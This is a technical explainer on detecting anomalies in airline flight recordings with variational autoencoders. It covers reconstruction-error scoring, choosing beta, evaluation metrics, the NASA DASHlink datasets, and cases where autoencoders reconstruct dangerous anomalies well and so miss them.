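# Anomaly Detection in Flight Data with Variational Autoencoders: Reconstruction Error, Thresholds, False Alarms and Certification

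## What would a monitor trained on normal flights add to existing flight data checks?

Anomaly detection in flight data means searching aircraft recordings for flights, or parts of flights, that depart from normal operation. Airlines already do a version of this with software that marks every flight that exceeds fixed limits chosen by experts, such as a maximum descent rate. Around 2020, researchers at NASA and elsewhere began testing a different method on airline data. A neural network called a variational autoencoder (VAE) learns what recordings of ordinary flights look like, and the monitor flags flights that don't fit. Nobody has to describe a problem in advance, but the monitor may flag unusual flights that are safe and miss dangerous ones that look close to normal.

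### What airlines record and check today

Every airliner carries a crash-protected flight data recorder, the "black box" that investigators recover after an accident. Many also carry a quick access recorder, which stores similar data in a form that airline staff can easily retrieve. Some quick access recorders can record over 2,000 parameters, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the FAA still lists as active guidance. The parameters include airspeed, altitude, engine speeds, control positions and autopilot settings, and most systems sample most of them once per second. At that rate, recording 2,000 parameters on a two-hour flight produces 14.4 million numbers.

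Flight data monitoring (FDM) is an airline's routine analysis of these recordings after landing. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013) describes it as a feedback loop in which the airline measures how its flights compare with its own procedures, corrects any problems it finds, and keeps measuring to see whether the correction worked. The International Civil Aviation Organization made FDM a standard for air transport aircraft over 27 tonnes from January 2005. In the United States, FDM is called FOQA and is voluntary for airlines.

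The data reach the analysts after a delay. When staff collect removable media from the aircraft, the FAA gives a typical interval of 3 to 20 days, though wireless links can shorten this. Software then decodes the recordings and scans them for "events", and a team that includes experienced pilots reviews the results.

The main scanning technique is exceedance detection, which flags a flight when a recorded value crosses a preset limit. For example, by about 1,000 feet above the runway, an airliner should be at the right speed and on the right descent path, with its flaps and landing gear in position. To detect an unstable approach, the software checks each of these separately. Below 1,000 feet, it compares the airspeed with a reference landing speed, calculated from the aircraft's weight, plus a margin. It compares the descent rate with a limit, commonly 1,000 feet per minute. It also checks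 how far the aircraft has strayed from the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, and at 500 feet it checks that the flaps and gear are set for landing. The FAA's list of suggested events leaves most of the numerical limits blank because each airline sets them for its own aircraft and procedures.

A flight that crosses a limit does not necessarily have a problem. For instance, an aircraft that sidesteps to a parallel runway will deviate far from its original course, and the FAA expects analysts to weed out such cases. Existing checks therefore also produce false alarms, but an analyst at least knows which limit the flight crossed and by how much.

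In *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Unknown Hazards detection during Approach Phase*, Schwaiger, Fernández and colleagues describe a flight from their 2019 study of 35,000 approaches to one runway in Barcelona. Two to four nautical miles from touchdown, it descended at 1,150 feet per minute, above the usual limit. Its ground speed near the runway was about 150 knots although its airspeed was an ordinary 140, suggesting a strong tailwind. The tailwind doesn't fully explain the descent rate, because a standard three-degree path at that ground speed requires only about 800 feet per minute. For part of the approach, the aircraft was probably descending more steeply than that path. The team found the flight with a clustering algorithm, which groups similar flights and picks out those that belong to no group, but a simple limit on descent rate would also have caught it.

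Exceedance detection finds only what experts thought to define. If an aircraft's pitch and engine speed swing back and forth together all the way down the approach while every channel stays inside its permitted range, no rule fires unless somebody has written one for that combination. Airlines partly address this in FDM by also collecting routine measurements from every flight, such as the highest airspeed on final approach, and studying how they are distributed. This can reveal a drift across a fleet before any aircraft crosses a limit, but an analyst still has to choose which quantity to measure and where.

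There is some evidence that existing checks miss anomalies worth finding. Li (2013), in *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data*, compared two clustering algorithms with exceedance detection, the airlines' existing method, on 25,519 Airbus A320 flights. Both algorithms found operationally significant anomalies that exceedance detection could not identify. This supports searching without predefined limits, but Li did not test a VAE, so the result does not favor any particular network.

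### Compress, rebuild, compare

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a recording into a much shorter list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which approximates the recording from that list alone. Training adjusts both to bring the rebuilt recordings close to the originals. Because the list is short, the network cannot just copy its input and has to use regularities, such as the way airspeed, flap position and pitch normally change together before landing. *Anomaly Detection in Flight Operational Data Using Deep Learning* (Memarzadeh, Matthews and Weckler, 2023) applies such networks to landing approaches, compressing 160 seconds of 19 channels, or 3,040 numbers, into a list of 256.

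A VAE's encoder produces a probability distribution over the latent variables instead of the single point a plain autoencoder produces, and its training includes a penalty that keeps this distribution simple. Both are used the same way in anomaly detection. After training, the monitor compresses and reconstructs the data from a new flight, then measures the difference between the original and the reconstruction, called the reconstruction error. This error should be low for flights that follow familiar patterns and high for those that don't, so the monitor flags flights with high error for attention.

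That reasoning depends on the network's training data. The network can be trained only on nominal data, meaning recordings with no known anomalies, or on an airline's unlabelled recordings as they come, on the assumption that anomalies are too rare to matter much. *Recent Advances in Anomaly Detection Methods applied to Aviation*, a 2019 survey by Basora, Olive and Dubot, calls training on normal data alone "semi-supervised" and training on the unlabelled mixture "unsupervised". The term "semi-supervised" causes some confusion because other work uses it for networks that learn from a small number of labelled anomalies.

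Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues (2020) warned in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Flight Data Using Convolutional Variational Auto-Encoder* that a network trained on a mixture of normal and anomalous flights may learn to reconstruct the anomalies too. When the NASA group trained its VAE on nominal data only, the share of flagged flights that were truly anomalous rose by 36.8 percentage points, and the share of anomalous flights it caught rose by 27.3 points, according to a 2023 presentation by Memarzadeh and colleagues.

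However, a person or another program must first remove the anomalies from the training data. Schwaiger and colleagues gave each of their 35,000 approaches an outlier score from the clustering step and set aside the top 5%, or 1,750 flights. The cut-off fixed that number in advance, so it is not an estimate of how many approaches were abnormal. If experts or exceedance rules do the cleaning, an anomaly that nobody has thought of stays in the training set, labelled "nominal". This is a problem because the method is mainly meant to find such anomalies.

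### Four uses with different demands

Analysis after landing is the closest to current practice. The airline has the full recording and time to study it. The model programme in the FAA guidance, for example, allows seven business days for a preliminary check of whether the data are valid. A false alarm gives an analyst some extra work. Here a VAE would supplement the exceedance rules by adding flights to the review list, and experts would still decide whether any of them mattered.

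Live monitoring from the ground has far fewer channels available. Memarzadeh and colleagues connected a trained VAE to a stream of radar tracks containing position, altitude and ground speed. When the program detected a landing at one of 30 major US airports, it gathered the last 20 nautical miles of the track, computed the reconstruction error and wrote a report if the error exceeded a threshold. The possible anomalies it flagged included a business jet that made a short turn onto final approach at Philadelphia and an Airbus A321 that may have been misaligned with its runway at Denver. Because the program ran only after landing, it could not have warned anyone during the approach. *DAE* (2021) describes an autoencoder for ADS-B, the position messages that aircraft broadcast. This autoencoder scores short time windows one by one, which makes it better suited to monitoring a flight still in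 the air.

Equipment health monitoring is used to find failing parts rather than badly flown approaches. The benchmark *Pneuma* (2026) contains recordings from four types of airliner for studying faults in bleed air systems, which take hot compressed air from the engines for uses such as cabin pressurisation. Maintenance engineers act on the alarms, and an unusual manoeuvre that would interest a safety analyst is mostly a nuisance to them.

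An on-board monitor would work during the flight. It might warn the crew or check another learned component, such as a network that locates the runway in camera images, by testing whether incoming images resemble the network's training images. This is the most demanding use because there may be only seconds to react, no analyst reviews the alarm first, and a false alarm could lead a crew to abandon a safe landing. The monitor would also have to satisfy the rules for airborne equipment, which do not apply to software in an airline's safety office. Engineers have tested a neural network for landing anomalies on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, so at least some detectors of this kind can run on small hardware. But the NASA, Barcelona and ADS-B work all took place on the ground, so it provides only indirect evidence about cockpit warnings.

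### NASA's approach recordings

Airline recordings are confidential, so much of the published work relies on a few public collections. The most important here is a set of landing approaches on DASHlink, NASA's site for sharing aviation data. According to *Pneuma*, its recordings come from a single type of regional jet in commercial service.

In the reference version of the dataset, NASA researchers labelled 30,522 windows of 160 seconds each. A window runs from shortly before the aircraft passes 1,000 feet to shortly after it passes 500 feet, and starts earlier if that stretch takes less than 160 seconds. About 66.7% of the windows (roughly 20,360) are nominal. Another 22.9% have a speed anomaly, a deviation from the target landing speed; 7.2% have a path anomaly, a significant departure from the glideslope; and 3.2% (roughly 980) have a flap anomaly, in which the flaps extend late. Most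 of the landings were at Minneapolis–Saint Paul, Detroit and Memphis.

NASA's *DASHlink multi-class anomaly classification data*, the documentation for the public files, lists 20 channels per window, including airspeed, altitude, flap position, glideslope deviation, pitch, roll and wind speed. Studies that cite "the DASHlink data" do not all use the same material, however:

- Matthews (2022), in *Curated 4 Class Anomaly Detection Data Set*, released a larger collection of about 99,000 flights with the same four classes.
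- Memarzadeh and colleagues used 19 channels, with 18,313 windows for training and 6,105 for testing.
- Akbari Asanjan, Memarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder using Random Fourier Transformation*, used 16,000 flights and ten channels.

Scores from these versions are not directly comparable, because a network with ten channels may lack the channel that shows the problem most clearly.

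The labels have two further limitations. Each window is either nominal or has exactly one type of anomaly, whereas on a real approach an aircraft that is too high can easily end up too fast as well. More seriously, airlines already know how to define all three anomalies, so rules could find them without a VAE. Detecting them is a reasonable test of whether the method works at all, but it is little evidence that the method can find unknown hazards. Take-off data have the same weakness. *Anomaly Detection in Aeronautics Data with Quantum-compatible Discrete Deep Generative Model* (2023) describes a data set in which a flight counts as anomalous if its airspeed drops by more than 20 knots in the first 60 seconds after it leaves the ground, while the true number of operationally significant anomalies is unknown. If a detector flagged some other real hazard in those recordings, it would be scored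 as a false alarm.

### How to count hits and false alarms

Four measures recur in this field, and all of them come from the same table of counts. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 flights, of which 40 are truly anomalous (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly anomalous | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Normal | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged flights that are truly anomalous, here 30 of 78 (38%). Recall is the share of anomalous flights that the monitor flags, here 30 of 40 (75%). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.51. The false alarm rate is the share of normal flights that the monitor flags, here 48 of 960 (5%).

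The false alarm rate, which is the share of normal flights that are flagged, is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. In this example the false alarm rate is only 5%, yet 48 of the 78 alarms (62%) are false because normal flights greatly outnumber anomalous ones. Accuracy, the share of all flights that the monitor sorts correctly, is even less informative, because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 96%.

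Precision also depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. A third of the labelled DASHlink windows are anomalous, compared with 4% of the flights in the table. With the same 75% recall and 5% false alarm rate, the monitor's precision would be about 88% on the DASHlink data instead of 38%.

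## How does a variational autoencoder turn a flight recording into an anomaly score?

Before a VAE can compress and rebuild a flight, the software has to cut a window from the recording and put its channels on a common scale. Researchers use at least four different scores for the reconstruction, and the choice affects which flights rank highest on an analyst's list.

### Cutting and scaling the window

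The network needs inputs of a fixed size. NASA's researchers cut one window per flight at a fixed point, such as the first 60 seconds after lift-off, so that the same position in two windows corresponds to roughly the same stage of flight. *Anomaly Detection and Fault Disambiguation in Large Flight Data* (Reddy, Sarkar and colleagues, 2016) instead uses overlapping windows along the recording. These can cover a whole flight, but the network then has to learn every phase they include.

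Scaling matters because the channels have different units. NASA's public files give altitude in feet and vertical acceleration in g. An altitude error of 50 feet squares to 2,500, while an acceleration error of 0.5 g, which passengers would feel, squares to 0.25. Without scaling, altitude would dominate both the training and the score. One remedy is the z-score, which subtracts the channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The other is to map the channel's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. The constants for both come from the training data.

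Neither method weights channels by their importance for safety. Altitude falls throughout every approach, so if the software pools all the seconds in the window, the standard deviation of altitude mostly reflects the ordinary descent. A worrying 50-foot deviation can then become a small number.

The calculations below use a window of 160 seconds and 20 channels, or 3,200 numbers. They assume z-scored channels and a typical reconstruction error of 0.15 per number. The squared errors of an ordinary window then add up to 3,200 × 0.15² = 72 and average 0.0225.

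### Encoding, sampling and decoding

For each latent variable, the encoder outputs the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian (a bell curve) of plausible values. The software draws one value from each curve, and the decoder turns the resulting list, $z$, into a rebuilt window.

The random draw creates a problem in training, which works by calculating how a slight change in each network weight would change the result. That calculation can't pass directly through a random draw. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the paper that introduced the VAE, solved this with what they called the reparameterization trick. The software draws a number $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

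$$z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

The randomness now comes only from $\epsilon$, and $z$ depends on $\mu$ and $\sigma$ through ordinary arithmetic. If $\mu = 0.8$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = -0.5$, then $z$ is 0.75. Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $z$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 lowers $z$ by 0.005, so training can adjust both.

Kingma and Welling rejected an older way of estimating these effects as far too noisy. With their own method, a single draw of $\epsilon$ per recording was enough as long as each training step used a batch of about 100 recordings. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) calls the procedure "doubly stochastic" because both the recordings and $\epsilon$ are chosen at random.

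### The training objective

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over the latent variables, and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder's distribution over recordings. The prior, $p(z)$, is the same for every flight, usually a standard Gaussian for each latent variable. The first term, the expected log-likelihood, is high when the decoder assigns a high probability density to the actual recording, averaged over draws of $z$. The second is the KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another.

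With Gaussian latent variables, the divergence has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

A latent variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the KL divergence term. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2, and keeping it at 0 but narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 adds 1.8. The term therefore penalises precise values as well as unusual ones, and the decoder needs precision to tell one flight from another.

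The first term becomes a squared error if the decoder's output for each of the $D$ numbers in the window is a Gaussian with its own mean $\hat{x}_i$ and the same fixed variance $s^2$. The means make up the rebuilt recording. Taking the logarithm of the Gaussian formula and adding up gives

$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)$$

The last part is constant, so the log-likelihood rises only when the squared errors fall. Using the squared error as an anomaly score therefore ranks flights by the first term of the objective.

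Kingma and Welling showed that, with $\beta = 1$, the objective never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log of the density that the whole model assigns to the recording. A high value therefore guarantees that the recording is likely under the model. A low value may mean that the recording is unlikely, or only that the encoder's distribution is a poor approximation for that flight. With $\beta$ below 1, a high value no longer guarantees that the recording is likely.

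### What beta does

The weight $\beta$ controls how much detail about an individual flight passes through the latent variables. At $\beta = 0$ there is no penalty, and the network is in effect a plain autoencoder. At a very high $\beta$, the encoder gives almost the same output for every flight, so the decoder can do little better than return an average flight, and the score measures the distance from that average. A useful setting lies between these extremes, where the network reproduces common variations but not rare ones.

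In 2020, Memarzadeh and colleagues showed the effect on take-offs, using only the airspeed channel, two latent variables and training data that included anomalies. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the network reconstructed anomalous take-offs with low error too, so the error did not distinguish them well from normal ones. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it reproduced only the common pattern, and detection improved considerably. However, normal and anomalous flights now overlapped in a plot of the latent variables, where they had formed separate groups at the lower $\beta$.

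A low $\beta$ sometimes works better. The same team got its best results on Yahoo web traffic data with a $\beta$ of 0.001, because the normal series varied so much that a tightly constrained network couldn't reproduce them. An airline whose approaches vary a lot between airports might have the same problem.

In *Anomaly Detection in Aeronautics Data with Quantum-compatible Discrete Deep Generative Model*, Templin, Memarzadeh and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 100 and chose 60 for take-offs and 30 for late flaps. They found that performance was very sensitive to $\beta$ and much less sensitive to the number of latent variables. They used labelled flights to choose $\beta$. Training needed no labels, but an airline looking for unknown hazards has no labelled examples of them with which to tune $\beta$.

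The values 0.5 and 60 are not directly comparable, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on how the software computes the other term. For a window of 3,200 numbers, a $\beta$ of 60 in a program that adds up the squared errors is equivalent to 0.019 in a program that averages them. Changing the assumed variance $s^2$ also shifts the balance, so a published $\beta$ is of little use without these details.

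### The convolutional VAE

Memarzadeh and colleagues designed a convolutional VAE (CVAE) for flight data. A convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the time axis and computes a weighted sum at each position. The same filter can therefore detect a pattern, such as a sudden pitch change, anywhere in the window. The team preferred convolutions to recurrent networks, which process a series step by step, because recurrent networks take a lot of computation to train on many channels and may miss short-range patterns.

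In a March 2020 presentation, Memarzadeh and colleagues showed an encoder with three parallel convolutional branches, whose filters cover 3, 5 and 7 samples, or the same number of seconds at one sample per second. A pooling step between convolutions shortens the sequence, so later filters cover more time. If pooling halves the sequence, two successive filters of length 3 span 8 seconds of flight, and two of length 7 span 20. The short filters suit quick control movements, and the long ones suit slower changes, such as the loss of airspeed before landing. The network joins the branches before the latent variables, and the decoder runs roughly the same structure in reverse.

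For the full take-off data, aviation experts sorted the channels into five groups: roll, altitude, pitch, speed and yaw. Each group has its own encoder and decoder, so the first filters combine only closely related channels. All five groups share one latent space. The model can represent relationships between groups, such as the way airspeed responds to pitch, only through the shared latent variables. If a flight's pitch and airspeed each look normal but don't fit together, the decoders may be unable to reproduce both from the same latent values, which raises the error.

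How much the grouping helps is unclear. Templin and colleagues replaced the five encoders with one in 2023 and reported better detection on similar take-off data. But they also used 7 channels instead of 20, so the simpler design may not explain the improvement.

### Four kinds of score

**Mean squared error** is the most common choice. It is easy to compute and to break down by channel or by second, but it has no natural scale. For example, the live radar monitor of Memarzadeh and colleagues gave the business jet at Philadelphia a score of 341 and the Airbus at Denver 344. Interpreting these scores requires comparing them with the scores that the same network gives to ordinary landings.

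**Binary cross-entropy** is an alternative for data scaled to the range 0–1. For each number it is

$$-\left[x\log\hat{x} + (1-x)\log(1-\hat{x})\right]$$

Kingma and Welling used this formula for binary data, where $x$ is either 0 or 1 and $\hat{x}$ is the predicted probability of a 1. Templin and colleagues applied it to continuous flight channels in their late-flap study and found that it captured reconstruction error better than squared error did.

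On continuous data, however, this score does not fall to zero when the reconstruction is perfect. A value of 0.5 that the network rebuilds exactly adds 0.69 to the total, while a value of 0.02 rebuilt as 0.10 adds only 0.15. Part of the score depends on where a channel's value falls in its range, so two perfectly rebuilt flights can score differently. The formula also fails when a new flight goes beyond the range of the training data. If $x$ is 1.2 and $\hat{x}$ is 0.99, the result is about −0.91, so an extreme value makes the flight look more normal. Software can clip such values to 1, but this hides how far they exceeded the range.

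**Reconstruction probability** accounts for how predictable each number is. In An and Cho's method (*Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, 2015), the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number. The method draws several samples of $z$, decodes each one, computes how probable the original data are under each decoded distribution, and averages the results. A low average indicates an anomaly.

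Suppose the network's reconstructions of wind speed and flap position are both off by 0.6. If the decoder's standard deviation is 0.6 for wind and 0.1 for flaps, the wind error is one standard deviation and the flap error is six. Apart from a term that depends only on the variance, these errors add 0.5 and 18 to the negative log-likelihood, whereas the squared error would be the same for both. This weighting is an advantage for flight data, which mixes noisy channels with steady ones. However, the decoder may learn a tiny variance for a channel that hardly ever changes, and then a trivial deviation dominates the score.

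For continuous channels, the decoder gives a probability density, which can exceed 1 and changes with the units. In the example window, with the standard deviation set to 0.15 to match the typical error, the log of the density is about +1,530, while the log of a probability cannot be above zero. An and Cho's argument that a probability makes thresholds more objective, since 1% means the same for any data, therefore does not hold for these channels, and the threshold still has to come from the scores of normal flights.

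The new score mostly did better than a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error in their tests on handwritten digits and network intrusions. But they changed the network as well as the score, so the tests don't show how much the score contributed.

**The full objective**, with its sign reversed, adds the KL term to the reconstruction term. In principle this can catch a flight that the decoder rebuilds well from unusual latent values, but whether it does in practice depends on the assumed variance. A latent mean of 4 is very unusual under the prior and adds 8 to the KL term. The squared-error part of an ordinary window in the example is 36 if $s = 1$ and 1,600 if $s = 0.15$, so the extra 8 could matter a good deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

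*Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) proposes leaving the KL term out of the score for data in which some examples are more complex than others. An approach with several speed and heading changes takes more latent information to describe than a straight one, so its KL term can be higher even when nothing is wrong. The NASA work uses the reconstruction error alone, which seems a sensible default for flights that vary this much.

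### Why the same flight can get two scores

The decoder works from a random draw, so running the same window through the network twice gives slightly different reconstructions and scores. A flight close to the alarm threshold might be flagged on one run and not on the next. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the score still depends on a single random draw.

One solution is to average several draws. Templin and colleagues scored each flight ten times and used the mean. The random scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so if single scores vary by 5%, averages of ten vary by about 1.6%.

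The other solution is to skip the draw and decode the latent mean, which means setting $\epsilon$ to 0. This takes one pass and always gives the same answer. The squared error is usually somewhat lower than the average over draws, because it leaves out the error that the scatter in $z$ causes, so an airline has to compute its threshold with the same method it uses to score new flights. Decoding the mean also discards the spread of the latent values, which might itself be a warning sign. An and Cho presumed that anomalous data would produce a wider spread, but they did not test this separately.

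Neither remedy removes the randomness of training. Templin and colleagues trained each network 16 times from scratch. For one type of network, the runs settled into different states, some of which separated normal from anomalous flights less cleanly. Averaging ten draws from one of these poorer runs makes the score stable, but it still separates the flights poorly.

### A worked example: flaps 15 seconds late

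Suppose the flaps extend 15 seconds late in the example window, but the decoder reconstructs them as extending on time. For those 15 seconds, the reconstructed flap channel is off by 2 scaled units, and every other number still has its usual error of 0.15.

Each of the 15 bad samples contributes 2² = 4 instead of 0.0225. The total squared error rises from 72 to 72 + 15 × (4 − 0.0225) = 131.7. Dividing by 3,200 gives a mean of 0.0411, or 1.8 times the ordinary value. The result is very different if the average covers fewer numbers:

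| Numbers averaged | Ordinary flight | Late flaps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole window (3,200) | 0.0225 | 0.0411 | 1.8-fold |
| All 20 channels during one late second (20) | 0.0225 | 0.221 | 9.8-fold |
| Flap channel, whole window (160) | 0.0225 | 0.395 | 18-fold |
| Flap channel during the 15 late seconds (15) | 0.0225 | 4 | 178-fold |

The anomaly is the same in every row. It affects 15 numbers, which the whole-window average mixes with 3,185 ordinary ones. Adding sensors dilutes it further, so with 100 channels the same late flaps would raise the whole-window score by only 17%. A flap error of the same size that lasted 3 seconds would raise the score by the same amount in the original 20 channels.

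Normal flights don't all score close to 0.0225, so a 1.8-fold increase might not stand out. In rough air, the network may reconstruct every channel slightly less well. If its typical error rises from 0.15 to 0.20 in all channels, the whole-window score also rises 1.8-fold. The monitor then ranks a harmless flight in rough air the same as one whose flaps were late. Scores for individual channels separate the two easily, because rough air raises every channel's score 1.8-fold, while late flaps raise one channel's score 18-fold.

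A monitor should therefore keep the errors by channel, and preferably by short stretches of time, and compare each with its own normal range. Exceedance rules mostly check each channel in isolation, but the network rebuilds the flap position from latent variables that also describe speed, altitude and pitch. The flap error can therefore reveal flap settings that are normal in themselves but wrong for the rest of the approach. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) likewise says that methods that compress many channels together can detect a breakdown in the relationships between channels that separate checks would overlook.

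The shared latent variables also make the channel scores harder to interpret. An odd flap movement can shift the latent values and worsen the reconstruction of airspeed or pitch, so the channel with the largest error isn't necessarily the source of the problem. Scoring twenty channels separately also gives a normal flight twenty chances to exceed a limit. Some anomalies cause small errors in many channels, and an average over the whole window may detect these better because it combines the weak evidence from each channel. It makes sense to compute both the channel scores and the whole-window average.

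All these figures depend on the decoder's reconstruction showing the flaps extending on time. If it reproduces the delay instead, the error of 2 disappears from every row of the table, and changing the type of average cannot recover it.

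## Why can a dangerous anomaly be reconstructed well?

A VAE's training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of the training flights but doesn't determine how the decoder will reconstruct other flights. If the flaps extend late, the decoder may not rebuild them as extending on time. Detecting anomalies by reconstruction error therefore depends on the network reconstructing unfamiliar data badly, which it often does. *Interpreting anomaly detection of SDSS spectra* (2025), a study of light from galaxies, found that a VAE's reconstruction error was a reliable guide to unusual spectra. But the method has also failed on aircraft data because this assumption did not hold.

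### A crash that looked like a descent

*DAE*, which presents an autoencoder for aircraft position broadcasts, trained several detectors on about 1,000 European flights from late 2020. It then altered recordings of later flights to imitate crashes, giving them falling altitude, negative vertical speed and decreasing ground speed. The detectors included an LSTM autoencoder, which processes a recording step by step, and an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits of the data separate one example from the rest.

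| Detector | Recall on invented crashes | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| VAE | 42.6% | 3.7% |
| Isolation forest | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| DAE | 92.9% | 0.4% |

The LSTM autoencoder missed almost everything. The team's explanation is that the crash resembled an ordinary descent, which the decoder had learned to reconstruct. It was abnormal because of where it happened, and a short window of altitudes and speeds doesn't show that the nearest suitable airport is hundreds of kilometres away.

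DAE has one encoder but separate decoders for climb, cruise and descent. A program sorts the windows by flight phase, and a hand-written rule assigns flights more than 300 km from the airport to the cruise decoder. That decoder has learned only cruising flight, so it reconstructs a sudden descent poorly. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the extra decoders. It also doesn't show that the VAE beat the LSTM autoencoder because it was variational, since the VAE also set its threshold differently.

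The separate decoders had a drawback. In recordings of the Ryanair flight that was forced to divert to Minsk in May 2021, DAE reacted sooner than the LSTM autoencoder but flagged only 30% of the anomalous windows, while the LSTM autoencoder flagged 64%. DAE's score fell back to normal after the main turn, probably because the descent decoder tolerates changes of direction.

All three autoencoders also missed at least 92% of the windows in which the team had shifted every reported position by about 132 km. DAE's inputs include the distance between successive positions but not the positions themselves, so a constant shift barely changes what the model has to reconstruct.

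### Zero error far from the data

Every value in the invented crash was fairly ordinary. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, showed that a network can also perfectly rebuild data far outside anything in its training set. Their proof begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the first few. If the columns of $V$ are these directions, PCA rebuilds a recording $x$, measured from the average, as $xVV^T$. Now take any point $a = cV^T$, which is a combination of the directions kept. Because $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

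$$\hat{a} = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The error is zero for every $c$, so the point can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the same directions. Its encoder is $VC$ and its decoder is $C^{-1}V^T$ for some invertible matrix $C$. When the two are multiplied, $C$ cancels out, so the same proof applies.

On a three-degree approach path, descent rate is proportional to ground speed. Suppose normal approaches follow this path exactly and average 140 knots with a standard deviation of 10. Their descent rates then average 743 feet per minute with a standard deviation of 53. In scaled units, each flight's ground speed and descent rate are equal, so all the flights lie on a diagonal line, and a linear network with one latent variable can reconstruct them perfectly.

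An aircraft that flies the same path at 200 knots is 6 standard deviations above average in both channels, but its error is zero because it lies on the diagonal. Another aircraft flies at 140 knots but descends 53 feet per minute too fast, which puts it at (0, 1). The network reconstructs it as (0.5, 0.5), for a mean squared error of 0.25. The score therefore flags the trivial deviation and misses the dangerous one, which a simple speed limit would catch.

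Bouman and Heskes use a diagonal line for their nonlinear example too. A ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. To rebuild points on the diagonal, the network needs only one ReLU unit, with a bias large enough to keep the unit's input positive for all the training data. Points further up the line also keep the input positive, so the network behaves like a linear one and rebuilds them perfectly. In the flight example, it would not detect excessive speed, but if the speed fell far enough below the normal range, the unit would output zero and the error would grow.

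In experiments with small networks trained on synthetic tables of two-dimensional points, networks with ReLU units reconstructed some areas well outside the data almost perfectly, in one case better than much of the area occupied by normal points. Networks with sigmoid units, whose output levels off at high and low inputs, mostly avoided this, but deep sigmoid networks are hard to train.

For images, the pair trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent variables on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They decoded points from across the latent space and looked for images that the network would reconstruct well. One shape that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal image was 8.47.

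This proves that blind spots exist, but gives little indication of how often a real anomaly would fall into one. The pair searched for these images deliberately, and the decoder had produced them, which probably makes them easier to rebuild. The blind spots depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. Some disappeared after one round of training and came back in the next. This instability is a concern because good results on normal data don't show whether a particular network has a blind spot.

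*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment using the other seven digits as anomalies. The same design, with two latent variables, reached an AUC of 0.866, and increasing the number to nine raised the AUC to 0.893. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original network therefore detected most real anomalies, and limiting it to two latent variables seems to have made it worse.

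### What changes in a variational autoencoder

None of the networks that Bouman and Heskes tested was variational. For linear networks, the difference can be worked out from Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*. They proved that the best possible linear VAE matches probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA with random noise. Combining their formulas for the encoder and decoder gives, for each direction $j$ that the network keeps,

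$$\hat{x}_j = \left(1 - \frac{\beta s^2}{\lambda_j}\right)x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the flight's deviation from the average in that direction, $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data in that direction, and $s^2$ is the decoder's assumed variance. The result is for $\beta = 1$, but raising $\beta$ has the same effect here as raising $s^2$. A linear VAE therefore shrinks each deviation slightly towards the average. The error is no longer zero and grows with distance from the average, but it grows slowly in directions where normal flights vary a lot.

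The score rises slowly as an approach gets faster. If the approaches scatter enough that speed and descent rate have a correlation of 0.98, the variance is 1.98 along the diagonal and 0.02 across it. With $s^2 = 0.02$ and $\beta = 1$, the network shrinks deviations along the diagonal by 1%. If the monitor decodes the latent mean, it reconstructs the 200-knot approach as 5.94 in each channel instead of 6, which gives a score of 0.0037. The average normal flight scores 0.0101 because of its scatter across the diagonal. An aircraft would have to fly about 100 knots too fast to score as high as an average normal flight.

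With $\beta = 20$, the shrinkage is 20%. The 200-knot approach then scores 1.47, compared with 0.05 for an average normal flight, and stands out clearly. A VAE can therefore detect this kind of anomaly, which the linear autoencoder misses, but only if $\beta$ is high enough, and the right value depends on the data.

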